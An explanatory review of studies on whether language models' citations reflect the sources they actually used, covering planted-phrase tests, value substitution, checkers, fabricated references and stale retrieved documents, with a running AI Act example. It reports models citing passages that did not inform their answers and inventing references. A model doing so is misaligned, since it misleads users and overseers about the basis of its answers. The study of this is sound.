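If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the context shouldn't move it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues had Command R+ answer questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a phrase the model had cited, typically two to four tokens long, appended it to a different document and asked the question again. The phrase reappeared in 63 to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, they checked whether the model now cited the altered document for the phrase.

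It did so in 12% of cases when the altered document was random, 57% when the document was relevant to the question but the model had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised. They measured how often a document is cited after a phrase is planted in it, and ordinary documents contain no planted phrases. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase in its answer, so it may often have added the altered document to the original citation instead of replacing it.

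Khan and Bhuyan ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the original. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model then gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

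They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. An altered passage might attract citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they subtracted the rate without planting:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original context, and because the model always chose its most probable token, it would repeat its original answer, without that citation. On Natural Questions, the model followed the planted words in 52 of 371 cases, so the attributable rate is 14.0%.

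The control matters more in other versions of the experiment. Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. All of these passages were among the citations before the planting and 79 to 90% were afterwards, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations. When the researchers instead swapped in a passage from an unrelated question without planting anything, the models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

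The table gives the attributable rate, in percent, for the main version. Khan and Bhuyan tested the base model and three search agents that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
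| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate at roughly one in seven on questions about Wikipedia passages. That figure matches the results on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is one in eleven on QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, and about one in 34 on RAGTruth's web pages. A rate measured on one collection of documents is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

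None of the agents cited detectably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search scored 3.0 points lower than the base model. The experiment would probably have caught a change of seven points or more, but it could have missed a smaller improvement. A simple explanation is that the training rewarded the agents mainly for final answers that matched a reference, and no part of the reward depended on the citation.

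The agents may behave differently in normal use. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair but kept the agents from doing the task they were trained for. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

### What a moved citation proves

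After the planting, the passage about the television episode contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the". The model was instructed to answer only from the passages, so it might simply be following instructions when it cites the passage that contains the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading and have not checked by hand how often it applies. That reading seems generous in the Ledger case, because the planted fragment ends before naming the role, and the article that states the whole fact was still in the context.

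A bigger limitation is that the test doesn't show where the answer came from. The citation could move whether the model already knew the answer or read Ledger's name in the right article both times and matched words only when choosing the citation. A moved citation is therefore good evidence that the model chooses sources partly by matching words, but weak evidence that it answered from memory.

The test can also miss answers from memory. Suppose a model recalls that Ledger played the Joker and then finds the passage that best supports this. It would cite the article about Ledger both before and after the planting, and it would pass. With a single pasted document, as in the officer's case, there is no second passage for the citation to move to. So the 14% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many cited answers come from memory. The position of the planted words may also have affected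 the figure, since they always came at the end of the passage.

Wallat and colleagues also say that a faithful model should change its answer or rely on different evidence if someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document. They didn't test this, but Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did in *Cited but Unused*, by replacing a fact throughout the supplied passages. Some answers still gave the original fact, and they carried citations about as often as answers that followed the passages, even though the cited text now contradicted them. This is the same error as citing the new Act for the old date, except that in the experiment the memorised fact was the true one.

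### What makes a model open the bracket

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comes to write a citation. They gave the model simple questions and a one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", with an instruction to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then asked the same question with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. The measurement came just after the answer, where the model either opens a bracket or ends the sentence:

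D = logit of "[" − logit of "."

A positive D means that the model prefers to cite. To find out which parts of the model determine D, the researchers used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into the other. They scored each copy by how much of the difference between the runs it reproduced:

score = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

In a made-up example where D is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the copy, the score would be 3/6, meaning that the copied vector accounts for half of the change.

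Most tellingly, swapping the vector for the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that an early layer enriches the name where it occurs in the document, and that the name in the question then carries a mark that it has occurred before. Later layers combine this mark with other signals. No single attention head could restore most of the citation behaviour, but disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of it. The vector for the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

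They could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. When they multiplied the output of the parts that promote citing by 1.2, over 90% of missing citations appeared, and accuracy barely changed. Weakening the parts that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that answering and citing can operate separately inside a model.

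It is less certain that the two processes run in parallel, as van Dort and Heuss suggest, because they did not trace how the model produced its answers. The processes may share many parts. The irrelevant documents were also about other subjects, so the model could do the task well just by matching names. The experiment didn't test whether the model would also have cited a sentence that named Uganda but gave a different capital. Each document was also a single sentence, which is very different from a statute. On questions that required several documents, the model cited exactly the right set in 0.1% of cases, and the intervention raised this only to 2.4%.

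Still, name matching would explain the officer's case fairly well. The question and the pasted Act both mention high-risk systems, so the model would cite the Act whatever date it had just written.

### References recalled from training

A chatbot can also cite a source that nobody gave it. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without a search tool for references in four academic fields, and checked 69,557 of the references against scholarly databases. The works that did exist were mostly famous. Their median citation count was about 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median work in these fields.

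All ten models were also less reliable on recent work. The databases could not confirm 74% of the references when the prompt asked for recent and influential work, compared with 55% when it asked for seminal and foundational work. Both figures exceed the 42% for all the references, so they presumably cover only some of the prompts. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Naser suggests that the gap exists because older works appear in more of the training documents.

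If legal sources work the same way, a model that cites the AI Act from memory will tend to recall the original version rather than the July amendment. Readers couldn't tell this from the reference, because the amended Act keeps its number.

Models may still prefer certain sources even when they don't have to recall them. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models panels of thirty real papers and had them choose up to ten from each. They invented the authors, changed the years and hid the citation counts, but all eleven models still concentrated their choices on a small subset of the papers. But the titles and abstracts were real, so the models may have recognised the papers that appeared most often in their training data.

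A model can also recall a real source but get its details wrong. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages and had the models supply it without searching. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 78% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 77%. But Opus listed those papers' authors correctly 79% of the time and Sonnet only 29%. Models typically got the first author right and invented the others. Some references paired a real title with an unrelated paper's identifier. In one case, the title was for a work on immunotherapy and the identifier belonged to an economics paper. A model could similarly name the right regulation but cite the wrong paragraph or an old web address.

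The five models released in 2026 still fabricated 35% of their references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, at 10%, but it declined to give a reference in 52% of its responses. These figures may be high, because 50 of the 69 passages had originally carried a fabricated reference, and it may be harder to find a real paper that fits them. Topaz and colleagues checked whether the papers existed, not whether they supported the passage or were still current.

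Web addresses show a similar mixture. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links cited by ten models and agents with search. They found that 3 to 13% of the links did not load and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so those addresses had probably never existed. Dead links that had once worked made up 6.6% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent but none of those from four other OpenAI models.

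Rao and colleagues interpret dead links that once worked as a sign that the system really searched, using a partly outdated index. That is plausible, but a model could also recall a dead address from training, and checking whether the page loads can't distinguish the two cases. The check also wouldn't flag a working link to a law firm's page with the original dates, which is the problem the officer has to worry about.

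Retracted papers are more like superseded laws, because the text remains available after the journal has withdrawn it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. The models recognised only 12 to 18% of them as retracted. A common explanation in their answers was that nothing in the supplied text indicated a retraction, so they seem to have relied too much on that text when they needed to recall the retraction from memory.

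Tools that can search also cite retracted papers. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools for overviews of the topics of 15 retracted papers. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases, and SciSpace, a tool for researchers, did so in 8. Labenbacher and colleagues could not determine whether the searches or the models caused these errors.

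In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, ChatGPT based its answers on retracted stem-cell papers for 74 of 93 questions, Grok 3 for 53 and DeepSeek for one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper each question was about. A model that doesn't recognise a retracted paper is unlikely to use it, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that a model is careful.

All these experiments show that models can recall sources that are wrong or withdrawn. None gave the model a current edition and counted how often it cited the superseded one instead, so the rate of that error is unknown.

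### Quotations that match no edition

No one seems to have measured quotations that mix old and new wording either. Rao and colleagues describe quotations that don't appear on the cited page as a problem that needs its own systematic study. Thelwall found a related error in which models told to copy out the retraction notice, if there was one, sometimes wrote a detailed notice with an invented publication history for a paper that no journal had retracted.

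A model could also mix remembered words into a quotation from the page, which is harder to notice. An amended article often keeps much of its old wording, so copying from the page and recalling from training lead to the same next word for long stretches. They differ only where the text has changed, such as at a date. If the memorised date scores higher, the model writes it inside the quotation marks it has already opened and continues copying.

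This is an inference from how models write, and some evidence suggests it doesn't happen often. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that models copied a sentence about as well when it contradicted their memory as when it agreed. But the task was clearly to copy, whereas a chatbot explaining a statute may quote and explain it at the same time. The officer can check for this error more easily than for the others, by searching the pasted Act for the quoted sentence.

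## Can a citation checker catch an answer that came from memory?

The standard automatic check on a citation uses an entailment checker, a second model that judges whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. This tests whether a citation is correct, but a citation is faithful only if the passage also influenced the answer. To find out whether the check catches unfaithful citations, researchers first need to know which answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues identified these answers by value substitution, replacing a fact throughout the supplied passages.

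### How value substitution works

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They skip values that also appear in the question.
3. They replace the value everywhere in the passages with a false one. By default, they move a year by 18 to 40 years.
4. They ask the question again. If the model now gives the false value, it used the passages. If it repeats the original value, it answered from memory. If it gives neither value, or both, the case normally doesn't count.

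In one case, the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. In another, the passages gave 1967 as the year of the first iPhone. The same model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, an absurd answer that did come from the document.

The table shows the results for 800 questions from ASQA, a public set of factual questions.

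| Model | Claims from memory | Rate | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, although the differences among the three largest could be chance. Llama answered from memory about twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size, so the model family matters too. The two smallest models often left out citations. The other four cited sources for 89 to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no help in judging where a claim came from.

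### What changes the rate

The rate also depends on how far the researchers moved the date. The rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model when they moved the date by two to five years, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Some of these answers from memory reflect good judgement, since a model should doubt a page that puts a modern event in the wrong century. The July amendment moved the AI Act's high-risk dates by 12 to 16 months, so the lower figures are the better guide to a case like the compliance officer's.

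An early version of the test gave higher rates because Abbas and colleagues had edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 in the title would appear to have remembered it. People who checked 97 of the automatic labels disagreed with 18, 15 of them because of this mismatch. The researchers corrected the titles and dropped cases in which the question revealed the value. These changes lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

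In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model also did something the test had not allowed for. It gave the document's value, but mentioned the one it remembered and objected to the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that "this could be an error in the provided information". All the other models together produced only six such answers. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the document. Leaving them out would raise the 14-billion-parameter model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

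An answer like this would give the officer the current date and also reveal that the model remembers another one.

### Why the entailment checkers failed

Abbas and colleagues measured each checker by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which shows how well a score separates two groups. Here every claim gets a suspicion score, and

AUROC = P(S_m > S_d) + ½ P(S_m = S_d)

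where S_m is the score of a randomly chosen claim from memory and S_d that of a randomly chosen claim from the document. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

An entailment checker treats low support as suspicious. The main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and no result was distinguishable from chance. Three other checkers did about as badly. Comparing each claim only with its cited passage didn't help either, and the score for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.53.

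Abbas and colleagues argue that no citation checker could catch an answer that came from memory, because the model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their argument is a good one for ordinary documents. In the earlier example, the page cited for Berlin does support the answer, so comparing the two texts can't reveal that the model never used the page.

But the argument can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so a model that repeated it had no agreeing passage to cite. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passages contained the claimed value for none of the 35 memory claims, compared with 96.5% of the 373 cited claims from the document. A plain text search for the value would have flagged all 35 memory claims and only about 13 of the others, for an AUROC of 0.98. The search has an unfair advantage, because the researchers also used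 text matching to remove the values. Still, the text the checker read contradicted the memory claims, and the checker gave them more support on average (0.33) than the others (0.21).

The average score was only 0.21 even though nearly all of those claims had their value in the cited passage, so the checker rarely detected the support. This is perhaps because an answer sentence often combines several facts, and a passage may state only some of them. The researchers also used only the support score, which can be equally low whether a passage contradicts a claim or doesn't mention it. A contradiction can hardly stand out if most claims already score low.

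Other studies describe weaknesses that may have contributed:

- Entailment models can reward shared wording. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), one gave high support to the meaningless fragment "Bar is at" because its words overlapped with the passage.
- They can miss support that depends on an earlier sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a checker that found no support for a claim about the programming language Plankalkül because the source sentence called it "it". Adding more context often exceeded the checker's limit of 512 tokens.
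- The rule for combining scores can hide what the checker found. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), a small checker was right on 74% of one set of scientific claims, about as often as large language models, but on only 27% of another, where they reached 79 to 84%. The rule compared support with contradiction and ignored how strongly the checker had judged the text to be neither.

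### Checkers can learn to compare numbers

Better training helps, so the failure is not inevitable. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) took true claims, replaced their numbers with random ones and gave them to large language models along with evidence containing the right numbers. Without any worked examples, the models rejected 79 to 97% of the altered claims. They generally did worse when the false number was written out in words.

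A follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), found that Qwen3-8B caught 87% of randomly replaced numbers before any special training. After training on unaltered claims, it caught only 12.5%, apparently because it had learned to confirm whatever looked like a familiar true claim. After training that included altered numbers, it caught 99.5%. Abbas and colleagues used different models with different training, so this doesn't prove why their checkers failed. But it is good evidence that training can cause a checker to miss changed numbers, and that a checker can be trained to catch them.

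The follow-up also tests a case much closer to a stale answer, in which the claim stays the same and the evidence changes. It uses a dataset from *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), which pairs a claim with a Wikipedia sentence before and after a factual revision. On revisions that changed a number, the untrained Qwen3-8B was right 91% of the time. The version trained on altered claims did worse, at 78%. For instance, it accepted $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". Training on both kinds of change brought accuracy to 98%.

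Large language models can also check whole citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eight models on 624 pairs of claims and web sources, many with deliberate errors such as wrong dates and outdated information. The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest false claims and nearly all of the most obvious ones. But they also rejected 18 to 47% of the claims that the source supported, depending on the model.

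### What this means for a stale answer

A stale answer should be easier to catch than most answers from memory, because by definition it differs from the one in the document. The checker only has to detect that the cited text gives a different date, without determining where the answer came from. The same check would also catch a misreading of the document, which the officer would want to know about.

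A plain search is not enough for the AI Act, though, because it would find the old date in Article 113's general rule and pass the outdated answer. It would also pass an answer of 2 December 2026, which mixes the old and new dates, because the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives that date for some new prohibitions in point (a). The search works only if it is limited to point (c), which sets the dates for the high-risk duties.

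An entailment checker would also have trouble here. It would have to link point (c)'s reference to "Chapter III, Sections 1, 2, and 3" to the high-risk duties in those sections, and treat the exception as overriding the general date a few lines above. A large language model is more likely to manage this, but it may also have learned the old date in training.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how models grade answers when their memory conflicts with the reference answer. They replaced the right reference answer with a wrong one and told the models to grade by it. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. The graders' most serious error was to reject answers that matched the new reference. Sun and colleagues noticed the same bias in GPT-4o. A checker of this kind might reject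 the correct December 2027 date because the date in its memory is August 2026.

This problem looks smaller for newer models and for facts that change often. GPT-5 lost at most 1.3 points in the same test, and the graders followed the replacement more often on questions whose answers change quickly. An operator could lower the risk by asking the checker to copy the sentence that sets the date before judging the claim, since models copy conflicting text quite reliably.

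### Looking for memory in the model's probabilities

When the document and the model's memory agree, comparing the answer with the document can't show which one the answer came from, so a detector has to look at how the model produced it. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods of scoring a claim. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models for the main kinds of method.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
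|---|---|
| Probabilities at the disputed word, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Drop in the claim's probability when a passage is removed | about 0.6 |
| Support according to an entailment checker | 0.51 |

The best method runs the model over the same answer twice, once with the passages and once without them. Suppose the model gives the date "1037" a probability of 80% without the passages and 90% with them. The date probably came from the model's memory. If the probability instead rises from 5% to 90%, the passages must have supplied the date. The most successful version compared how widely the model spread its probability over all possible words, not just the probability of one. Averaging over the whole sentence weakens the signal because most of its words have nothing to do with the date.

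Removing a passage works less well because other passages may contain the same fact. If they do, the model's confidence in the date drops only slightly, whether the model read the date or remembered it.

Even 0.79 overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers knew which word to examine. A real detector has to check every number in the answer, and doing so lowered the score for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67. The method also needs word probabilities that companies don't expose for their leading closed models.

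A deeper problem is that the method detects whether a model can recall a value, not whether its answer came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims. When given the edited passages, it repeated that value from memory for only 29 of these claims and followed the passages for the other 191. The detector's AUROC on these 220 claims was just 0.65.

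Abbas and colleagues did not test detectors that read a model's internal vectors, but Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They compared the vectors of nine open models with and without a supplied document, and could tell documents the models had probably trained on from newer ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. They stress that this doesn't identify the source of any single answer. The method would be little use to the officer, because the amended Act would count as new to the model whether the model read it or ignored it.

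### Why most flags would be false alarms

A detector that ranks claims fairly well can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm, because most claims don't come from memory. The share of flags that are right, called the precision, is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of claims that come from memory, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of all other claims that it wrongly flags.

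Take 1,000 claims, of which 80 come from memory, and a detector that catches half of those and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. (These numbers are invented, but 8% is close to the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| From the document | 92 | 828 | 920 |
| Total | 132 | 868 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 132 flags (30%) are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims came from memory, the same detector would flag 5 of them and 99 others, so 5% of its flags would be correct.

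The same arithmetic applies to checkers that compare texts. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 citations don't support their claims, and that a checker catches 90% of them but also rejects 18% of the sound ones, the lowest rate Leung and colleagues measured. It would miss only 8 bad citations, but it would flag 166 sound ones along with the 72 bad ones, so its precision would also be 30%.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of each error. If missing a memory claim is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging pays only when

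precision > 1 / (1 + c)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging an answer is worthwhile only when precision is above 50%. Abbas and colleagues reached a precision of at most 45%, so they concluded that their detector was not accurate enough to act on. At a precision of 30%, flagging is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

For the officer, a false alarm means rereading part of an article, while a missed stale date could mean a mistaken compliance plan, so a threshold well below 50% would be reasonable. But a user who gets too many warnings may soon stop reading them. The largest reduction in weighted errors Abbas and colleagues found was 46%, for the 14-billion-parameter model when a miss counted as five times as bad as a false alarm, and it required flagging 35% of all claims.

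## What happens when the supplied documents are old, or old and new together?

A model that always followed the supplied document would never override it with a memorised date, but it would also repeat an old document's outdated rules, even if it had learned the newer ones in training. In a year or two, most new chatbots will probably have memorised the AI Act's amended dates, while many web pages will still give the original ones.

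### Old documents that overturn correct answers

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which an established rule or recommendation was reversed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. The researchers first asked each model the questions without a document and kept those it answered correctly. They then asked those questions again, this time supplying a single dated sentence that gave the old rule.

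On the medical questions, the old sentence overturned 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 53 correct answers (30%) and 19 of Qwen2.5-7B's 51 (37%). Labelling the sentence "most current" raised Qwen's rate to 61% but Llama's only to 34%. Instead telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen. Compared with the old sentence alone, that instruction made each model lose 19 more correct answers and saved none.

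A similar instruction made all five of Jeripity Venkata's models follow the document every time. An operator who adds such an instruction to stop a chatbot from answering from memory also makes it easier for an old page to mislead the chatbot.

It is a little unfair to count all of these as failures, since a model that prefers the document when told to is following instructions. The 30% and 37% are therefore the better measure of what models do by themselves. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers that an old sentence overturned under the stronger instruction.

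| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |

Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but when given one, it gave wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions and 12 of the 46 legal questions it had previously answered correctly. It isn't clear why medicine fared so much worse than the other fields.

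With current documents and the same instruction, six models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. The current sentence corrected 97 to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without it. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can use documents but don't reliably judge which ones still deserve trust. However, the current sentences supplied answers the models didn't know, whereas the old ones had to displace answers they already knew. Some of the difference between the results for old and current documents may therefore come from how firmly the models had memorised the answer, rather than from any recognition that a document was old.

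Telling models to rely on their memory instead would not solve the problem. Without documents, all 12 models in the study did worse on recent medical reversals than on long-settled ones. GPT-4o got every settled question right but only 76% of the recent ones. The recent questions may also be harder, but recent changes are where people most need a document.

### Changing only the date of the question

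To find out whether models notice that a rule has expired, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources give the end date of the old rule. Each model saw the same old evidence, the same question and the same two possible answers twice. The first time, the prompt gave a current date on which the old rule still applied. The second time, it gave a date after the rule had ended. The score was

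G = R(still valid) − R(expired)

where R is the share of questions on which the model chose the old answer. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
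|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched their answers on only 6 and 7 of the 50 questions, but they switched on 47 to 50 once they had the end date.

The low scores in the first column are partly due to the difficulty of the task. A 2015 guideline may still apply in 2026, so the publication date alone isn't enough to tell whether it is outdated. To switch correctly, a model must have learned in training that the rule changed, and roughly when. With an explicit end date, it only has to compare two dates. Consistent with this explanation, the attention heads that carried the date's influence on the answer also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates and numbers.

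For the AI Act, a 2024 date on the original text may therefore help a chatbot little. A note that this version of Article 113 stopped applying on 27 July 2026 should help a large model much more.

Recognising that a document is old may not stop a model from following it. Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to label the medical recommendations as current, superseded or uncertain. It labelled all 87 old ones superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. Yet when it was told to follow the document and answer the questions, it still lost 35 of its 53 correct answers. The labels and the answers came from separate prompts, so the model could not see its labels when it answered. It might do better if it wrote the label first.

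### Why search returns the old version

Many RAG systems choose passages by embedding, which turns the question and every stored passage into vectors. The system then ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. The score is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which generally means that the texts are about the same thing. It contains no term for time.

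The compliance officer's question mentions high-risk duties but no date, because the date is what the officer wants to know. Both versions of Article 113 match the question about equally well. If the original scores 0.81 and the amended version 0.80 (invented numbers), the original ranks first, although the scores don't measure which version is law.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a search ranks an outdated fact first when an AI agent stores short facts over time. An agent might store that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and later that he rides for TotalEnergies. The test used 468 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, with one sentence for each version. For questions about the current value, an embedding search ranked an outdated sentence first 53.0% of the time. BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the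 question, did so 59.2% of the time. Each fact had about two versions, so the searches did no better than picking one at random.

Full documents cause the same problem. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier and much larger benchmark, with 96,124 questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The researchers' search engine held both old and new versions of the pages. Its top five results included a current page for 87.1% of the questions they tested and an outdated one for 88.4%. When they lowered the scores of older pages, the figure for outdated pages fell to 49.5%, but the figure for current pages also fell, to 70.2%, presumably because newer pages on other subjects outranked some of the right ones.

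Sorting by date also depends on correct dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking formula that gave similarity and recency equal weight, with a small bonus for words indicating that a document replaced an earlier one. With correct dates, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. With incorrect dates, it never selected the current document. A law firm's page with the original AI Act dates could cause this problem if a recent website redesign had given the page a new date.

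### Searching by version

A search system can avoid some of this by recording which version each passage comes from. In *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025), a language model extracts the title and version number of every document. The system then links the versions in order and stores the changes between them. If a question names a version, the system searches only that version's text.

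VersionRAG was tested on 100 questions about 34 software documents. In one example, the question concerns a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Ordinary RAG also retrieves passages from versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, which describe the function's status differently. With DeepSeek-R1 70B writing the answers, VersionRAG got 90% of all the questions right and ordinary RAG got 58%. On the 20 questions about the content of a particular version, VersionRAG scored 100% and ordinary RAG 55%.

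The gain was much smaller with Llama 3 8B, at 55% against 47% overall. Huwiler and colleagues also wrote the benchmark around the kinds of question their system handles. The officer's question is harder in one respect, because it doesn't specify a version. The system would have to infer that the officer wants the current law, and that the July amendment is in force rather than just proposed.

Old documents may do less harm in other collections. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions to compare BM25 with a system that selects only approved, current documents. The answers passed 90 to 93% of the time with BM25 and 97% with the other system. The lead author works for PromptOwl, a vendor in this field, and 30 questions are too few to conclude much from a gap of that size.

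### Both versions in the context

If the search returns both versions, the model has to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues gave models one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages, then added an outdated passage. Every prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers.

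| Model | Without the outdated passage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 | 53.7 |

The share of wrong answers, as opposed to admissions of uncertainty, rose from 4–5% to 15–20%. Adding a third irrelevant passage hardly changed Llama 70B's score, so the extra length was not the cause.

Murshed found that a model can answer wrongly even when the first search result is correct. The study compared two search set-ups. For each of the 468 questions, both set-ups put the same sentence first, but one left old versions of the fact among the other four results and the other removed them. Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the old versions and 32.7% with them. GLM-4.6, a larger open model, scored 97.9% without them and 68.4% with them.

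These sentences had no dates, so the models had no fair way to tell which was current. When Murshed added the year beside each sentence, Qwen scored 98.3% in both set-ups and GLM lost only 1.5 points because of the old versions.

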